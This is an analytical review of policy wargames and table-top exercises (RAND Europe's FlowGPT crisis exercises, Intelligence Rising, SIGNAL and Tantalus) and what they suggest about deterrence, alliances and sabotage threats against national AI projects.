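RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, ran three table-top exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis where criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model developed with their own government's support, for large-scale cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

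The officials found it difficult to act against the company because doing so would have meant admitting that their policy had failed and damaging a firm they considered a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they relied on what the company told them. A host state could plausibly resist foreign demands to restrain a company for the same reasons, even if it had the legal power to act.

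In the second half, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials could no longer reduce the danger by controlling FlowGPT. The organisers wrote this into the scenario, so it isn't independent evidence that open models have that effect. The officials' response is more informative. They discussed protecting critical infrastructure and debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They saw a need for international cooperation but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

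Shamir and colleagues do not list threatening another state among the main subjects of discussion. That may be because the attackers were criminals rather than a government with a project to sabotage. The three countries also played separately, so France could neither wait for Germany to act nor offer to share the burden.

CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of a full-day exercise that the think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. The participants came from government, academia and business. Including companies is useful, but a business participant discussing Canada's future is in a different position from a player whose company will lose the game if the government shuts down its project.

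### Firms as players in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all in the same race. The facilitators published their observations in 2024, after overseeing 43 games in four years.

In the simulations, races made the world less stable, and avoiding disaster depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Governments and companies had trouble aligning their interests. Cybersecurity had a large effect on AI development, and unexpected crises could change its direction.

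This is some evidence against treating a country and its AI companies as one player. The agreements also fit Kilgour and Brams's finding that pacts in a truel are fragile, although these teams had more complicated aims. But the account draws on the facilitators' experience, so it is better evidence of which patterns recurred than of how often. The games also predate MAIM, and they focused on two governments, so they provide little evidence about what a middle power would do.

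### SIGNAL's three countries

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) uses SIGNAL, a three-player online wargame, to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. These weapons are designed to produce particular effects, such as a small explosion or an electromagnetic pulse that disables equipment.

Three fictional countries, Green, Purple and Orange, compete over five rounds to gain resources, build towns and bases, and avoid losing territory. Each round has three phases:

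1. The players place tokens on the map to signal where they might act, and lay action cards face down. They can bluff, but preparing a card uses up a token.
2. They decide which of the prepared actions to carry out, in a random order.
3. They collect income and update their scores.

Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has none, but it has the same conventional forces as the others and slightly better access to resources. Reddie and Goldblum analysed 425 games with 1,275 players, some recruited through a university laboratory and an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Green and Purple had only large nuclear weapons in 209 games, and also had tailored ones in the other 216. In a separate survey, 208 people said what they would advise their country's leader to do in similar crises.

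The table shows the rates implied by the published estimates.

| | Large weapons only | Large and tailored weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Games with nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Games with nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents recommending nuclear use | 33% | More than 60% |

Tailored weapons made a large difference in the survey but no statistically significant difference in the game. The game's results don't rule out a moderate effect, since they are compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 81% when players have tailored weapons. Survey respondents could also recommend as many responses as they liked. Only about 9% of those with large weapons and 15% of those with both kinds ranked nuclear use first, and that difference was not significant.

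This contrast is a reason to be cautious about the survey experiments on reputation. People advising an imaginary leader don't face an opponent who can retaliate, and they may choose differently when facing one.

Players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of SIGNAL games, which is a reason for caution about the game itself, because no state has used one in war since 1945. Reid Pauly's *Would US Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) found that American officials and other elite players in Cold War wargames were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In SIGNAL, players with national security experience were about as likely as others to use them, so recruiting more such players might not lower the rate. Giving players something real to lose might lower it, although a laboratory cannot reproduce stakes as high as the loss of a city.

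SIGNAL also has a known last round, in which players can attack without fear of retaliation. About 37% of games reached that round without nuclear use, and players used nuclear weapons in 26% of those. If every game ran for five rounds, the average rate in the earlier rounds was about 22%, only slightly lower than in the last. But in a truel, players who foresee a last round start shooting sooner, which would raise the earlier rate too. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with games that end unpredictably.

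### Deterrence observed in Tantalus

In Tantalus, the successor to SIGNAL, three players develop their countries' mining, infrastructure and manufacturing, and can attack each other with conventional, cyber or nuclear weapons. The game ends after a random number of rounds, between 12 and 18, according to Sandia Lab News (2024), the newspaper of the US nuclear weapons laboratory that helped create both games.

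Each round, players secretly choose an action, exchange threats, and can then change their choice before it takes effect. Researchers can therefore see when a player plans an attack and drops it after a threat. Historians can rarely see this, which is why Huth and Russett disagreed so strongly with Lebow and Stein about which cases counted as successful deterrence.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports results from 394 games with 1,090 players. Threats of cyberattack were less likely than nuclear threats to make players change their plans. Players planning a cyberattack were as likely to be deterred as those planning a conventional one. But players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyberattack, apparently because they saw such attacks as inevitable.

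The first result gives reason to doubt MAIM's threats of cyber sabotage, but it isn't a direct test, because players in Tantalus threatened to punish an attack, not to disable a project before it succeeded. The other results are more encouraging for states that want to protect their AI projects from sabotage. Warning a potential attacker might work better than these states expect, provided that the attacker believes it could be identified.

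### Did third players join in, and did anyone enforce?

SIGNAL's Orange player has no nuclear weapons, and the players compete for the highest relative score, so Orange seems well placed to stay out while the other two fight, like the weakest player in a truel. Reddie and Goldblum observed players asking for protection under another's nuclear weapons, proposing no-first-use agreements, and making and breaking alliances. Third parties therefore took part in the bargaining, and promises among three players again proved unreliable.

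Reddie and Goldblum do not report how often Orange joined, stayed out of or exploited a fight. They left Orange out of their analysis of individual players because it had no nuclear weapons to use. Slides by Reddie (2024) listed alliances, and attempts to split them, as subjects for future research. The game recorded every move, so researchers could still count how often Orange attacked a country that was already fighting.

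This would still not be a full test of Zagare's model, because Orange could attack at any time without waiting for the first challenger. A closer test would vary whether the third player could join a conflict and compare how often the first challenger started one. Reddie and Goldblum ask whether a game with ten players would unfold differently from one with three, but their experiment did not vary the number of players.

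The exercises provide even less evidence about who would volunteer to stop a dangerous project. RAND's players represented one government, and each European cabinet played alone, so nobody could free-ride on another state. Intelligence Rising gives players more opportunity to free-ride, but the facilitators' general observations don't establish how often players left enforcement to others. Players in Tantalus were reluctant to make threats over cyberattacks, possibly because they thought threats would not work, which would be a simpler explanation than free-riding.

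A new game could test the volunteer's dilemma directly. One player would run a forbidden project, either two or five others could strike it, and the project's owner could retaliate. If retaliation took away half of what an enforcer gained, theory predicts at least one strike in 75% of games with two enforcers and 58% with five. Researchers would need about 120 games of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. That would take about 1,080 players, roughly as many as played Tantalus. Recruiting that many people online is feasible, but with senior officials, at 15 to 20 per session, the experiment would take more than 50 sessions.
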